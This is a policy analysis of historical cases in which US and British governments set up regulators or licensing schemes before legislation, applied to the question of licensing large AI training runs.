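A clear licensing law was not enough to produce an industry. The first licensed launch took place in March 1989, more than four years after the Act. Logsdon (2019), in *Space Commercialization*, attributes the slow start to competition from the government-subsidised shuttle. Reagan withdrew the shuttle from most commercial work in August 1986, after the loss of Challenger. Companies also struggled to insure against damage from failed launches, and in 1988 Congress agreed that the government would bear part of that risk.

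The launch case is a weaker precedent for AI than its dates suggest. Rocket companies wanted the new licence because it replaced several permissions they already needed. A US company that trains a model in the US with its own staff needs no such permission today, so a training licence would add a burden, and a lead agency would have no existing permits to coordinate. The order also did not prompt the legislation, since Akaka had introduced his bill 14 months before Reagan signed the order.

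### Foreign investment

Congress took much longer to give legal powers to the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States. President Gerald Ford created this interagency committee, chaired by the Treasury, by Executive Order 11858 on May 7, 1975. Oil-exporting countries had grown rich after oil prices rose in 1973, and many Americans feared that these countries would buy up important companies. Ford asked the committee to monitor foreign investment and review purchases that might have major implications for the national interest.

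The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States could not block foreign purchases of American companies. A president who wanted to block one had to use another law, such as antitrust law, or, from 1977, declare an emergency under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Officials relied mostly on persuasion, and the committee met only ten times between 1975 and 1980. That may have suited the administration, because Treasury officials had hoped that creating the committee would dissuade Congress from restricting foreign investors.

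The politics changed in 1986, when the Japanese electronics company Fujitsu offered to buy most of Fairchild Semiconductor, a Californian chipmaker that supplied the US military. Fairchild already belonged to Schlumberger, a company under French control, but the commerce and defence secretaries objected to a Japanese owner. Fujitsu gave up in March 1987, although the government had issued no formal order against it. The affair showed that the government could stop a purchase by pressure, but had no ordinary legal power to do so if a buyer held out.

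In August 1988, 13 years after Ford's order, Congress passed the Exon-Florio amendment, which let the president suspend or prohibit a foreign takeover that threatened national security. Reagan delegated the work of reviewing deals to the committee that December. Because Congress had given the power to the president and not to the committee, the committee still existed only by executive order, although it now advised on the use of a statutory power.

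Even that power over takeovers was temporary at first. Congress had put it in the Defense Production Act, so it lapsed with the rest of that Act in October 1990. When Congress revived the Act in August 1991, it made the power permanent.

Congress wrote the committee itself into law only in 2007, 32 years after Ford created it, and did so because it disliked what the committee had done. In 2006 the committee had cleared a purchase that gave Dubai Ports World, a company owned by the government of Dubai, control of terminals at six American ports. Members of both parties were furious, and the company agreed to sell the American operations. The next year, the Foreign Investment and National Security Act set out the committee's membership and procedures and required it to report more to Congress.

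Congress passed a third law in August 2018, mainly because of concern about Chinese investment in American technology. The law extended the reviews to some minority stakes in companies with critical technology, important infrastructure or sensitive personal data, and to some property near military sites. It also required notice of certain deals and allowed the committee to charge filing fees.

Until then, notice had generally been voluntary, but a president could order a buyer to undo a deal years after completing it. Only clearance gave reasonable protection against that, so many buyers asked for it and waited. This was de facto licensing that rested on a statutory power. An AI developer that asks for a voluntary federal assessment gets no comparable protection, because no published rule exempts an assessed model from later export controls.

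### Export licences without an export law

Congress wrote export laws with end dates and repeatedly failed to renew them on time, so presidents had to keep the export licensing system going after its statute expired.

Ford faced such a lapse in September 1976 and kept the licensing rules in force by order, using emergency powers in the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917. During the lapse, Spawr Optical Research sent laser mirrors to the Soviet Union without the required licence. It later argued that there had been no valid rule to break. In 1982 the Ninth Circuit upheld its conviction, partly because Congress had known how the president was maintaining the rules and had approved. Under that reasoning, later approval by Congress has some of the effect of ratification, although the Supreme Court had been stricter in *Greene*.

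Later presidents used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act in the same way. The longest lapse began in August 2001, when the Export Administration Act of 1979 expired again. George W. Bush declared that foreigners' unrestricted access to American goods and technology was a national emergency, and ordered the licensing system to continue. He and his successors renewed the emergency annually for 17 years.

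A replacement had seemed close at first, when the Senate passed a new export law by 85 votes to 14 on September 6, 2001, but the House never agreed to it. Exporters and security-minded members wanted different things from a new law, and because the emergency order kept licensing going, neither side had to compromise. But for some years the maximum penalties under the order were lower than under the expired Act, and officials had to defend the confidentiality of licence applications in court.

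Congress finally passed the Export Control Reform Act in August 2018, in the same defence bill as the foreign investment reforms. Members were worried that China was acquiring American technology in ways that neither set of rules covered. The new Act has no expiry date. It repealed most of the 1979 Act but kept existing regulations and licences in force, so companies noticed little change on the day it became law. Congress also added the provision on emerging technologies that Howard Lutnick cited in his letter to Anthropic eight years later.

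This is the best evidence that a president can run a licensing system for a long time on emergency powers. But Congress had designed the system, and an agency, trained staff and rules were already in place. Emergency powers also suited export licensing because every export involves a foreign interest.

### Investment in Chinese technology

On August 9, 2023, Joe Biden declared an emergency under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and signed Executive Order 14105 to restrict American investment in Chinese technology. He was creating new restrictions rather than preserving those of an earlier statute. He told the Treasury to write rules that would prohibit some investments in advanced chips, quantum technology and AI in China, including Hong Kong and Macau, and require investors to report others.

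The rules took effect on January 2, 2025. They bar US investors from making covered investments in a Chinese company's development of an AI model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, or 10²⁴ if the training data are mainly biological sequences. Investors must notify the Treasury if the training compute is above 10²³ FLOP. Donald Trump left these rules in force when he revoked Biden's separate order on AI. The rules show that an executive can attach binding duties to training compute without a new law, as long as an existing statute covers the conduct. The duties apply to Americans who invest abroad, not to anyone who trains a model in the United States.

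Congress had been debating the idea since 2021. In July 2023, two weeks before Biden's order, the Senate voted 91 to 6 for a measure that would have made investors report such transactions. House negotiators removed it from the final defence bill. In December 2024, party leaders dropped investment restrictions from a spending deal at the last moment.

The Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act became law on December 18, 2025, as part of the defence act for fiscal 2026. That was 28 months after the order and less than a year after the Treasury's rules took effect. Long-standing concern about China seems to explain the law better than any single incident. By then the Treasury had also shown that such rules were workable, and investors had become used to them.

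Congress mostly codified the original design, in which the Treasury prohibits some investments and requires notice of others. It added hypersonic weapons and high-performance computing to the list of technologies and extended the restrictions to Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela. The Treasury has 450 days, until March 13, 2027, to write the new regulations, and its existing rules apply in the meantime.

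### How often does a statute follow?

The interval between executive action and a statute ranged from eight months to several decades:

| Arrangement | Interval | Legal authority meanwhile | What prompted Congress | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space launch | 8 months | Arms export, radio and aviation laws | Cost and delay of the Conestoga approvals | Codified the choice of agency; replaced the export licence |
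| Foreign investment | 13 years to a power to block deals; 32 to a statutory committee | Persuasion, backed by antitrust and emergency laws | The Fujitsu bid, then the Dubai ports deal | Created a new power, then codified the committee |
| Export licensing | 17 years in the last lapse | Emergency economic powers | Concern about Chinese access to technology | Kept the rules; replaced their emergency basis |
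| Outbound investment | 28 months | Emergency economic powers | Continuing concern about China | Codified and widened the rules |

No president in these cases forbade private conduct by order alone. Before Congress acted, officials compelled companies only where an existing statute already covered the conduct, and otherwise relied on persuasion. Three of the four arrangements involved foreign buyers, customers or companies, and the main permit in the fourth came from export law. Domestic AI training lacks that foreign connection, so a president would have less existing authority to use while waiting for Congress.

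All four cases were chosen because a statute followed, so they cannot show how often that happens. Estimating the frequency would require a list of all such arrangements, including those that presidents cancelled or that fell out of use. Some ended without a statute. Jimmy Carter's order on environmental regulations lasted from 1977 to 2025, and Congress never adopted it. Biden's reporting requirement for AI developers ended less than 15 months after he ordered it.

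The answer would also depend on the date of the count. In 1985, a researcher would probably have listed Ford's committee as a dead end, because it was ten years old, seldom met and had no power to stop anything. Trump's Super Intelligence Force is two months old, far too new to classify.

Even where a statute followed, it is unclear whether the executive action helped. Bills on space launch and outbound investment were already before Congress when Reagan and Biden signed their orders, and might have passed anyway. Ford's committee may have delayed legislation, since his officials offered it partly as a substitute. The long export emergency probably also delayed legislation by keeping controls in force while Congress was deadlocked. Naming an AI regulator by order could speed up a statute by settling which agency gets the job, or delay it by making it seem less urgent.

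## What happened where the licensing statute came first, came late or never came?

In space launch, foreign investment, export licensing and outbound investment, an executive arrangement came first and a statute later took over from it. Three other technologies followed different sequences. Congress made private production of nuclear material a crime before a private nuclear industry existed. In radio, the commerce secretary stretched an old licensing law until a court stopped him, and Congress passed a new one ten months later. In genetic engineering, federal officials attached safety rules to research grants, and Congress never passed a general licensing law.

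### Nuclear energy

The Army built the first atomic bombs without any statute on nuclear energy. It didn't need one, because the government owned the plants and the uranium, and the companies that ran the plants were its contractors. Harry Truman asked Congress for a permanent law in October 1945, two months after Hiroshima, and signed one on August 1, 1946, before there was a private nuclear industry.

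The U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* created a five-member Atomic Energy Commission and gave it prohibitions to enforce, including a ban on anyone else owning a plant that could produce enough plutonium or enriched uranium for a bomb within a reasonable time. The commission became the owner of all such material in the country and had to compensate the previous owners.

In 1947, a single act of Congress contained every part of a working licensing regime for atomic energy. A chemical company that owned a large uranium enrichment plant would have committed an offence, punishable by up to five years in prison and a $10,000 fine, or by death if the owner meant to injure the United States. Its suppliers would have needed a licence to make or sell the equipment, and the company would have needed another to take delivery of uranium ore. The commission could demand documents and summon witnesses,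 the FBI investigated violations, and a court could stop the company before it began. The act also provided for inspections, court review of the commission's decisions and whatever money the work required.

The Act left little room for commercial use of atomic energy. Before the commission could license a new civilian use, it had to report to Congress on the likely social and economic effects and then wait 90 days. The Act also generally barred licences for activities that produced plutonium. Uranium reactors produce plutonium as they run, so an electricity company could not own a commercial reactor.

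Congress changed this in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which Dwight Eisenhower signed on August 30. The U.S. Code's *Atomic Energy Licenses* (2015) makes it unlawful to build, acquire, possess or use a reactor without a licence from the commission. Dresden 1, a privately funded plant near Chicago, entered commercial service in 1960. The government still owned reactor fuel until Congress allowed private ownership in 1964.

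The eight-year wait for private licences probably did less harm than it seems, since nobody had a commercial power reactor ready in 1946. A more lasting problem was that the commission both promoted nuclear power and licensed it. After years of complaints that promotion was weakening safety reviews, Congress split the two jobs between separate agencies in 1974.

### Where the comparison with computation fails

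Mark and Scher liken AI chips to fissile material and new algorithms to nuclear science. The comparison has some basis, because chips and enriched uranium are both hard to make and come from a few very expensive plants. But in 1946 the government already had nearly all the fissile material in the country. Private companies own the AI chips, and buying those chips on the terms of the 1946 Act would be enormously expensive.

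Chips also have many more uses than plutonium. Congress could ban private ownership of plutonium without affecting ordinary businesses, but a similar ban on advanced chips would stop scientific computing and many everyday online services. A training licence therefore has to cover a use of the chips, which is harder to check than possession. An inspector who arrives a month late can still weigh plutonium, but chips look the same after a training run as they did before, so the inspector has to rely on logs. The trained model is also a file, which a thief can copy without removing the original.

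The 1946 Act's exemption for small research plants works much like a compute threshold. But physicists knew roughly how much plutonium a bomb needed, and better designs could reduce that amount only so far. Nobody has a comparable figure for the compute that makes a model dangerous, and better algorithms would keep lowering it.

In the 1946 Act, Congress also exempted research and development from the licence for using atomic energy, and it defined research and development to include the experimental production and testing of "models, devices, equipment, materials, and processes". A developer could plausibly describe almost any frontier training run that way. If Congress copied this exemption into an AI law, it might exempt most of what it wanted to license. The nuclear exemption was safer because researchers who produced fissionable material still had to keep records and accept frequent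 inspections.

### Radio under the 1912 Act

When Congress passed the Radio Act of 1912, radio mostly meant Morse code between ships and the shore. The Act made it a crime to send radio signals across state lines without a licence from the commerce secretary. An offender could be fined up to $500 and lose the equipment. Herbert Hoover, who became commerce secretary in 1921, therefore had a licence to issue and an offence to enforce. No US official has either for domestic AI training. But Hoover had no power to refuse a licence. The attorney general had advised in October 1912 that the Act gave the secretary no general power to regulate radio.

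Commercial broadcasting began in November 1920, when the Pittsburgh station KDKA reported the election results, and hundreds of stations opened over the next two years. Hoover called the industry to a series of conferences. According to a recollection published in American Heritage, apparently Hoover's own, the participants agreed to accept his decisions as umpire, "no matter what the legal right may have been", until Congress passed a new law.

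The Intercity Radio Company, which sent telegraph messages between New York and other cities, was less willing to defer to Hoover. Its licence expired in November 1921, and he refused a new one because he could not find a wavelength on which it would not interfere with other stations. In *Hoover v. Intercity Radio Co.* (1923), the Court of Appeals of the District of Columbia ordered him to issue the licence. It held that he could choose the wavelength that would cause the least interference but could not turn away a qualified applicant. The judges quoted a House committee that had compared the system to the registration of merchant ships.

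Hoover then tried to control stations through the terms of their licences. In September 1925 he licensed the Zenith Radio Corporation to broadcast from a site near Chicago for two hours each Thursday night, and only when General Electric did not want the time for its Denver station. That December Zenith broadcast outside those hours and on 329.5 metres, a wavelength the United States had agreed to leave to Canada.

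The government prosecuted Zenith and lost. In *United States v. Zenith Radio Corporation* (1926), Judge James Wilkerson of the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois held that Congress had written the operating rules into the Act and had not let the secretary add more. He reasoned that if the Act did let Hoover divide airtime between Zenith and General Electric, it gave him no standard for doing so, which would make its constitutionality doubtful. Wilkerson concluded that officials could not make conduct a crime when Congress had not done so. The shepherds in *Grimaud* had lost because Congress itself had made it a crime to break the agriculture secretary's rules.

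The two courts disagreed about whether Hoover could choose a station's wavelength, so he asked the Justice Department for its opinion. In July 1926 William Donovan, the acting attorney general, advised that Hoover could not assign wavelengths or limit a station's power or hours. Hoover stopped trying, and almost 200 new stations opened before February 1927.

When the new regulator began work in March 1927, it found 732 stations on 89 wavelengths, an average of more than eight on each, according to its first report (Federal Radio Commission, 1927). The agreed limit on using the six Canadian channels had also broken down, with 41 American stations on or overlapping them. The commission also counted 129 stations operating between the regular frequencies, where each could disturb three channels instead of one.

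Congress passed a stopgap resolution in December 1926. It limited new broadcasting licences to 90 days and, as the U.S. Code records, made every applicant waive any claim to a wavelength against the government. Calvin Coolidge signed the Radio Act on February 23, 1927, which gave the commission powers that Hoover had lacked. According to the Federal Judicial Center's *Early Radio in the Federal Courts*, the commission could refuse a licence, assign frequencies, and limit stations' transmitting power and hours, all according to the "public interest, convenience, or necessity". A refused applicant could appeal to a court.

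Congress was slower to provide money. The commission could afford only a small staff, and it opened in rooms that Hoover lent it at the Commerce Department.

### How bad was the interference, and who gained from the law?

*Radio Regulation Revisited* (Moss and Fein, 2003) traces the argument back to the economist Ronald Coase. In 1959 Coase accepted that interference had been a serious problem but thought Congress had chosen the wrong remedy. It could have created property rights in frequencies, like those in land, and let broadcasters buy and sell them.

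The economist Thomas Hazlett thinks Congress knew that courts could end radio interference without a commission, and rejected that option. He points to a November 1926 ruling in which an Illinois court ordered a newcomer to stay at least 50 kilocycles away from the Chicago Tribune's station, because the Tribune had used its frequency first. Hazlett (1987), in *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum*, argues that Congress combined the job of defining who may use which frequency without interference with the job of choosing who gets to broadcast. In his account, defining rights to frequencies would have ended the confusion, while choosing the broadcasters gave politicians influence over what stations said and protected established stations from competitors.

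Hazlett accepts that there was bedlam in late 1926. The dispute is over the years before it and why the bedlam began. In *Herbert Hoover's Radio Malware Turns 90*, Hazlett writes that the Commerce Department had kept order until then by protecting whoever came first. In earlier work that Moss and Fein quote, he argued that the chaos was "strategically introduced" to put pressure on Congress. A Hoover Institution review of Hazlett's later book quotes a suggestive complaint from Hoover's memoirs that one obstacle to legislation had been "the very success of the voluntary system we had created".

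That line shows Hoover saw the political problem, but not that he caused the chaos on purpose. A court and the Justice Department had both told him he lacked the power. He probably could not have appealed the Zenith decision, because it ended a criminal prosecution in the defendants' favour. But he could have looked for another test case or asked stations to keep to their agreements, and it is harder to explain why he did so little.

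The commission had some reason to make the situation it inherited look bad. By its own figures, about 82% of stations were still on regular frequencies, although many may have moved to a channel someone else was using. But the complaints began before the commission existed. In the summer of 1926, the trade magazine Radio Broadcast expected about 65 new stations and warned of "exasperating interference". The interference seems to have been real, and to have grown quickly once stations knew nobody could stop them.

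The same magazine predicted, largely correctly, that the confusion would strengthen the established stations and make the coming law more restrictive. The commission found places for all 732 stations in June 1927, but Hazlett says that about 200 soon had to close, most of them non-profit stations whose owners included universities and labour unions. According to ProMarket, radio manufacturers and every other major commercial interest in the medium had also wanted regulation.

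Moss and Fein agree that some people profited, but they don't think profit explains the law. They find in the congressional debates a persistent fear that a few companies would control a powerful new means of political persuasion. Private ownership of frequencies might have ended the interference but made that concentration of control worse. Jackson (2023), in *Dispelling Revisionist Myths Regarding Spectrum Property Rights in the 1920s*, calls the supposed superiority of a market in frequencies a myth that ignores the constraints on decision-makers at the time.

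### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria. Some worried that an altered bacterium, such as one carrying genes from a tumour virus, might escape and infect people. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues publicly asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments. Researchers generally complied, although no law required them to.

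In February 1975, about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how recombinant DNA research could resume. They agreed to match the safety precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment and to postpone the most dangerous ones.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, turned this approach into detailed guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from an ordinary laboratory (P1) to a sealed one with airlocks and showers (P4). For riskier work, scientists also had to use weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. The guidelines banned some experiments and generally banned growing more than ten litres of recombinant organisms at a time.

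The NIH enforced the guidelines through its grants, so a university that broke them could lose its funding. From January 1979, an institution that received NIH money for recombinant DNA work had to apply the guidelines to all such work, including privately funded projects. Martin Cline, a professor in Los Angeles, lost federal grants because he had given recombinant genes to two patients in Italy and Israel in 1980 without the required approval.

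Companies with no federal grants were free to ignore the guidelines, but said they would follow them. In 1980 the NIH set up a procedure for reviewing companies' plans and protecting their trade secrets. Eli Lilly asked to exceed the ten-litre limit so that it could make human insulin in bacteria, and the NIH agreed. Lilly had good reasons to ask, because it would need the Food and Drug Administration's approval to sell the insulin, and an accident at a company that had defied the NIH could have brought lawsuits and a much stricter law.

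The guidelines also had a gap that resembles the argument over what counts as training compute. They imposed heavy precautions on DNA taken from human cells, but not on the same sequence made by chemists. In 1978 a Harvard team trying to clone the human insulin gene had to borrow a high-containment laboratory at Porton Down, a British military site. The team at Genentech, a new Californian company, used synthetic DNA, worked in ordinary laboratories and succeeded first.

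Federal officials knew they could require little of companies. In March 1977 an interagency committee reported that no existing statute, or combination of statutes, clearly covered all recombinant DNA research, and recommended a new one. LawAI later searched for powers over AI and reached much the same answer. Several members of Congress introduced bills to regulate the DNA research. Senator Edward Kennedy wanted an independent commission to do it, while Representative Paul Rogers wanted to leave it to the health department. They also disagreed about whether cities and states could set stricter rules.

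The bills failed largely because the danger began to seem smaller. In 1977 scientists presented evidence that the weakened strain of *E. coli* used in most experiments could not easily colonise the human gut or cause an epidemic. Universities and scientific societies lobbied hard against the bills, and Kennedy withdrew support for his own bill that autumn. The NIH relaxed its guidelines in 1978 and several times afterwards, until most experiments needed no prior federal review.

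Some local governments did pass binding rules. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, halted the riskier work in July 1976. The following February it passed an ordinance that applied the NIH guidelines to every laboratory in the city, regardless of who funded it.

### Controls on dangerous pathogens

Congress had declined to legislate on gene splicing, but it later did so on dangerous germs. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with links to white supremacists, ordered plague bacteria by mail from a commercial supplier. Possessing the bacteria was not a crime, so prosecutors charged him with fraud over the order. In 1996 Congress told the federal health department to list the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, known as select agents, and to control their transfer. A laboratory that already held a select agent and never shipped it did not have to register.

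After letters containing anthrax killed five people in the autumn of 2001, Congress extended the controls to possession and use. A June 2002 law requires a laboratory to register before it holds a select agent, whether or not it receives federal money. The FBI checks the people who will have access, federal inspectors visit the laboratory, and unregistered possession can bring up to five years in prison.

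This licence is tied to listed items. A private company has to register before it stores anthrax, but it generally needs no federal permission to do a risky experiment on a virus that is not on the list. Donald Trump's officials acknowledged a gap of this kind in their 2026 policy on pathogen research.

### Which of these cases do large training runs resemble?

| Activity | Who did it | How easily outsiders could see it | The government's hold over private firms |
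|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear production, 1946 | The government and its contractors | Huge, specialised plants | Ownership, then a criminal ban |
| Broadcasting, 1926 | Hundreds of stations | Anyone with a receiver could hear a violation | A licence that officials could not refuse |
| Recombinant DNA, 1976 | Many universities and a few companies | Hidden inside ordinary laboratories | None directly; product approval came later |
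| Select agents, since 2002 | A few hundred laboratories | Hidden, but laboratories must register | Registration, inspection and prison terms |
| Training above 10²⁶ FLOP, 2026 | A small number of rich companies | Visible data centres, but hidden workloads | Federal purchasing and export controls |

The number of companies that train the largest models is closer to the number of participants in the nuclear programme than to the number of radio stations, which makes a voluntary agreement easier to reach. Most of the leading scientists in recombinant DNA could meet in one conference centre, and the September 2026 Accord needed only six companies. But having few participants does not ensure that an agreement lasts. Hoover's voluntary system worked for several years with hundreds of stations, then collapsed within months of one company defying him and winning in court. A developer that openly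 refused the government's requests could have the same effect if the others saw that it faced no consequences.

Training is harder to observe than broadcasting. A radio inspector could measure a station's frequency from across town. Officials can find a large data centre from its power supply and chip purchases, but they cannot easily see what the chips are computing. Overseeing an AI developer is therefore more like overseeing a gene-splicing laboratory in the 1970s, when enforcing the rules depended mostly on honest reporting by the people inside.

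The government's hold over private firms matters most for a licence, and in that respect the closest match to AI developers is probably the biotechnology companies of about 1980. They had private money and no legal duty to obey the NIH, but they expected to need government approval later and did not want to provoke Congress. OpenAI was in a similar position in June 2026, when it delayed GPT-5.6 at the administration's request. This pressure works best near the time of sale and is weaker during training, when a company may be years from needing approval or may plan to use the model only internally.

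The radio case also gives little reason to expect Congress to act quickly if voluntary control of AI failed. Radio interference annoyed millions of listeners and hurt established stations, so the industry itself demanded a law. An unlicensed training run doesn't disrupt a competitor's run, and the public might not learn of it until someone stole or misused the model.

Genetic engineering managed without a general licensing statute partly because its early dangers turned out to be smaller than scientists had feared. The NIH could then loosen its guidelines much faster than Congress could have amended a law. Finding that AI's dangers are also smaller than feared would weaken the case for an AI licence, but the evidence so far from Anthropic's Mythos and its successors suggests the opposite, at least for hacking.

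If Congress did want to license training, the select-agent law would be a poor template because it controls things that already exist. Officials could list a finished model's weights as dangerous and require anyone holding them to register, but by then the training would be over. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 is a better fit because it requires permission to build and use a facility, so the regulator can judge the plans and the operator before the facility produces anything dangerous.

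## How have other governments named regulators before legislating?

A US president who names a regulator cannot count on Congress to give it powers. A British prime minister normally leads the majority in the House of Commons, so a government that names a regulator can usually give it powers by statute later. Naming one early is therefore less risky, but ministers can also delay the statute for years, because hardly anyone else can get a bill through Parliament. China's cabinet can create some licences by itself, while the European Commission can act only where the EU's treaties and laws allow.

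### What British ministers can do without a statute

British ministers can set up an office without legislation. They may generally do anything that legislation does not prohibit or limit, according to revised guidance that the Treasury sent to departments in April 2026.

They cannot use that freedom to make other people's conduct unlawful. In the *Case of Proclamations* (1610), senior judges advised James I that he could not create a new offence by proclamation. A licence backed by a penalty would need an act of Parliament, or regulations under one.

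A regulator also needs Parliament's authority to charge fees, even if it already has the power to license. Just after the First World War, the government's Food Controller licensed a dairy company to buy milk in south-west England on condition that it paid twopence a gallon. The company accepted the condition but later refused to pay. In *Attorney-General v Wilts United Dairies*, the Court of Appeal held in 1921 that the charge was a tax Parliament had not authorised, and that the company's consent did not make it lawful. The House of Lords upheld the decision the next year.

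Parliament also has to approve each year's spending in advance, and it normally expects a specific statute for any function that will continue. The second requirement is a convention from a 1932 agreement between the Treasury and the Public Accounts Committee, the MPs who check how departments spend money, and HM Treasury's *Managing Public Money* still includes it. The convention has exceptions for temporary and cheap services. A ministerial statement in Parallel Parliament's *Public Expenditure* refers to "modest" expenditure, for which the annual Supply and Appropriation Act is sufficient authority.

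### The AI Security Institute

In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's government announced a £100 million taskforce on AI models. It became the AI Safety Institute that November, according to the OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026). The institute was part of the science and technology department, and no statute created it. Technology secretary Peter Kyle renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) on February 14, 2025, as ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025) reported.

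AISI's budget is well beyond "modest". In October 2026 the government promised it an additional £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Ministers can probably justify this spending under the Science and Technology Act 1965, which lets them pay for scientific research. They would find it much harder to justify a licensing office that way.

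AISI has no legal power over AI developers and tests their models under voluntary agreements. Those agreements proved fragile in September 2026, when the institute said in a letter that Anthropic had told it no organisation outside the United States had access to the Mythos 5.1 model. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* cites reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete.

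On October 12 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* attributes the interruption in testing to the Trump administration. Even if a British statute had made testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, it could not have made a US company defy an American export control, so it might have delayed the British launch without producing a test.

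Keir Starmer's government initially planned an AI bill. Kyle told technology companies that it would focus on large language models and turn the institute into an arm's-length body, according to eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*. The bill never appeared, and when an MP asked in July 2025 whether AISI would get statutory powers, a minister replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, as Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) records.

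Under the current prime minister, Andy Burnham, ministers have moved closer to legislation without committing to an AI bill. In August 2026 Narayan said he would consider binding rules if voluntary testing stopped protecting the public, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. In October he promised to "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, objected that his plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. Burnham has since set up a Cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*, and this too required no statute.

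Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, went further in September 2026 by introducing a bill to prohibit artificial superintelligence. The bill defines this as AI that can seriously damage the country's security by neutralising or getting around human authorities. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) explains that the bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, would also restrict "precursors", the resources that could help someone build such a system. The government declined to support the bill, as Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, and bills from individual MPs rarely pass without government support.

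In the House of Lords, Lionel Tarassenko proposed amending a cyber security bill already before Parliament to address statutory powers for AISI. According to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*, the department that introduced the bill no longer exists, and responsibility for it has passed to another department. AISI began in the abolished department. Ministers can just as easily move or close an office that has no statutory basis.

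In November 2026, a Commons committee instead called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session of Parliament and a new regulator separate from AISI. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* reports that ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, AISI would supply the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the limits. The regulator could pause high-risk training and testing, and delay or prohibit a model's release.

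So an executive body that starts early will not necessarily get the licensing power. The US Transportation Department got it in 1984 largely because Ronald Reagan had already chosen that department, whereas these MPs want AISI to remain an adviser. One practical argument for their approach is that developers may be more open with scientists who cannot punish them, though less so if the scientists passed everything to the regulator.

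### The Digital Markets Unit

Britain recently set up a competition regulator first and legislated to give it powers later. In April 2021 the government launched the Digital Markets Unit inside the Competition and Markets Authority. The unit was meant to write rules of conduct for the few technology companies with the most market power, but it began in what officials called "shadow" form, without the powers to do this.

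The authority that housed the unit already had statutory powers to block mergers and punish anti-competitive behaviour, and it kept using them. The unit could advise on the new law, hire specialists and study the markets, but it could not impose a code of conduct on Google or fine the company for ignoring one.

Ministers were slow to legislate. In 2022 they promised only a draft bill, and the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act did not become law until May 24, 2024. Its digital markets powers, which Parliament gave to the authority as a whole, took effect on January 1, 2025, nearly four years after the unit's launch.

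The preparation seems to have helped once the powers existed. The authority opened its first investigation, into Google's search business, within two weeks, and that October it designated Google as a company the new rules could cover. But for most of four years the large technology companies knew that the unit had no power over them. The regime also doesn't require companies to hold a licence, so even with its full powers the unit could not have refused them one. A designated company can keep operating while the authority writes the rules for it.

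### Licences for fertility clinics

From 1985 to 1991, a British body with no statutory powers issued licences for fertility treatment and research on human embryos. Louise Brown, the first baby conceived through in vitro fertilisation (IVF), was born in 1978. In July 1984, a government committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended a statutory licensing authority, which would allow research on embryos only up to 14 days after fertilisation.

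Many members of Parliament wanted to ban the research instead. *The politics of human embryo research and the motivation to achieve PGD* (PGD is the genetic testing of embryos before they are placed in the womb) draws on internal papers of the Medical Research Council, a public research funder. In November 1984 the council's staff understood that Norman Fowler, the minister responsible for health, was worried about pressure for a moratorium and would probably ask them for urgent self-regulation. The Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists was also worried. In December the MP Enoch Powell introduced a bill to prohibit creating or using human embryos except to help an infertile woman become pregnant. The Commons gave it a second reading in February 1985 by 238 votes to 66, but it never became law.

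The council and the college founded the Voluntary Licensing Authority that March. According to AIM25's archive record, *Joint Medical Research Council and RCOG Voluntary Licensing Authority*, a clinic or laboratory applied for a licence with details of any proposed research. Members of the authority normally visited the applicant before deciding whether to grant it.

The authority could therefore refuse a licence, but an unlicensed clinic broke no law. Kenneth Clarke, the health secretary, told MPs in April 1990 that each researcher was legally free to decide when to stop experimenting on an embryo (Hansard, 1990). Ministers had not created the authority, but Clarke said it had begun its work "at our request".

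Doctors still had good reasons to comply. The council paid for much of the research, the college influenced their professional standing, and Powell's bill had shown that the likely alternative was a ban. The American biotechnology companies that followed the NIH's guidelines around 1980 were in a similar position.

Accounts differ on how well the scheme worked. Clarke said that, as far as he knew, nobody had complained about it. But Montgomery, in *Rights, Restraints and Pragmatism*, refers to the authority's difficulties with practitioners who were confident enough to disregard pressure from their peers. Both may be right, since ministers could easily hear no complaints while a few doctors ignored the authority's advice.

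The authority itself wanted a statute. Lord Skelmersdale, a junior minister, told the Lords that it was among the roughly 70% of respondents to a government consultation who favoured an independent licensing body, while only 3% preferred voluntary control (Hansard, 1988).

They got what they wanted in the UK Parliament's *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990*, which became law on November 1, 1990. The Act made it a crime to create or keep an embryo outside the body without a licence. If the new authority's licence committee refused an applicant, the applicant could get a full rehearing before the authority and then appeal to a court on a point of law. The authority started preparing immediately, and a minister announced that it would take on its full powers on August 1, 1991, according to Hansard. The voluntary scheme had lasted more than six years.

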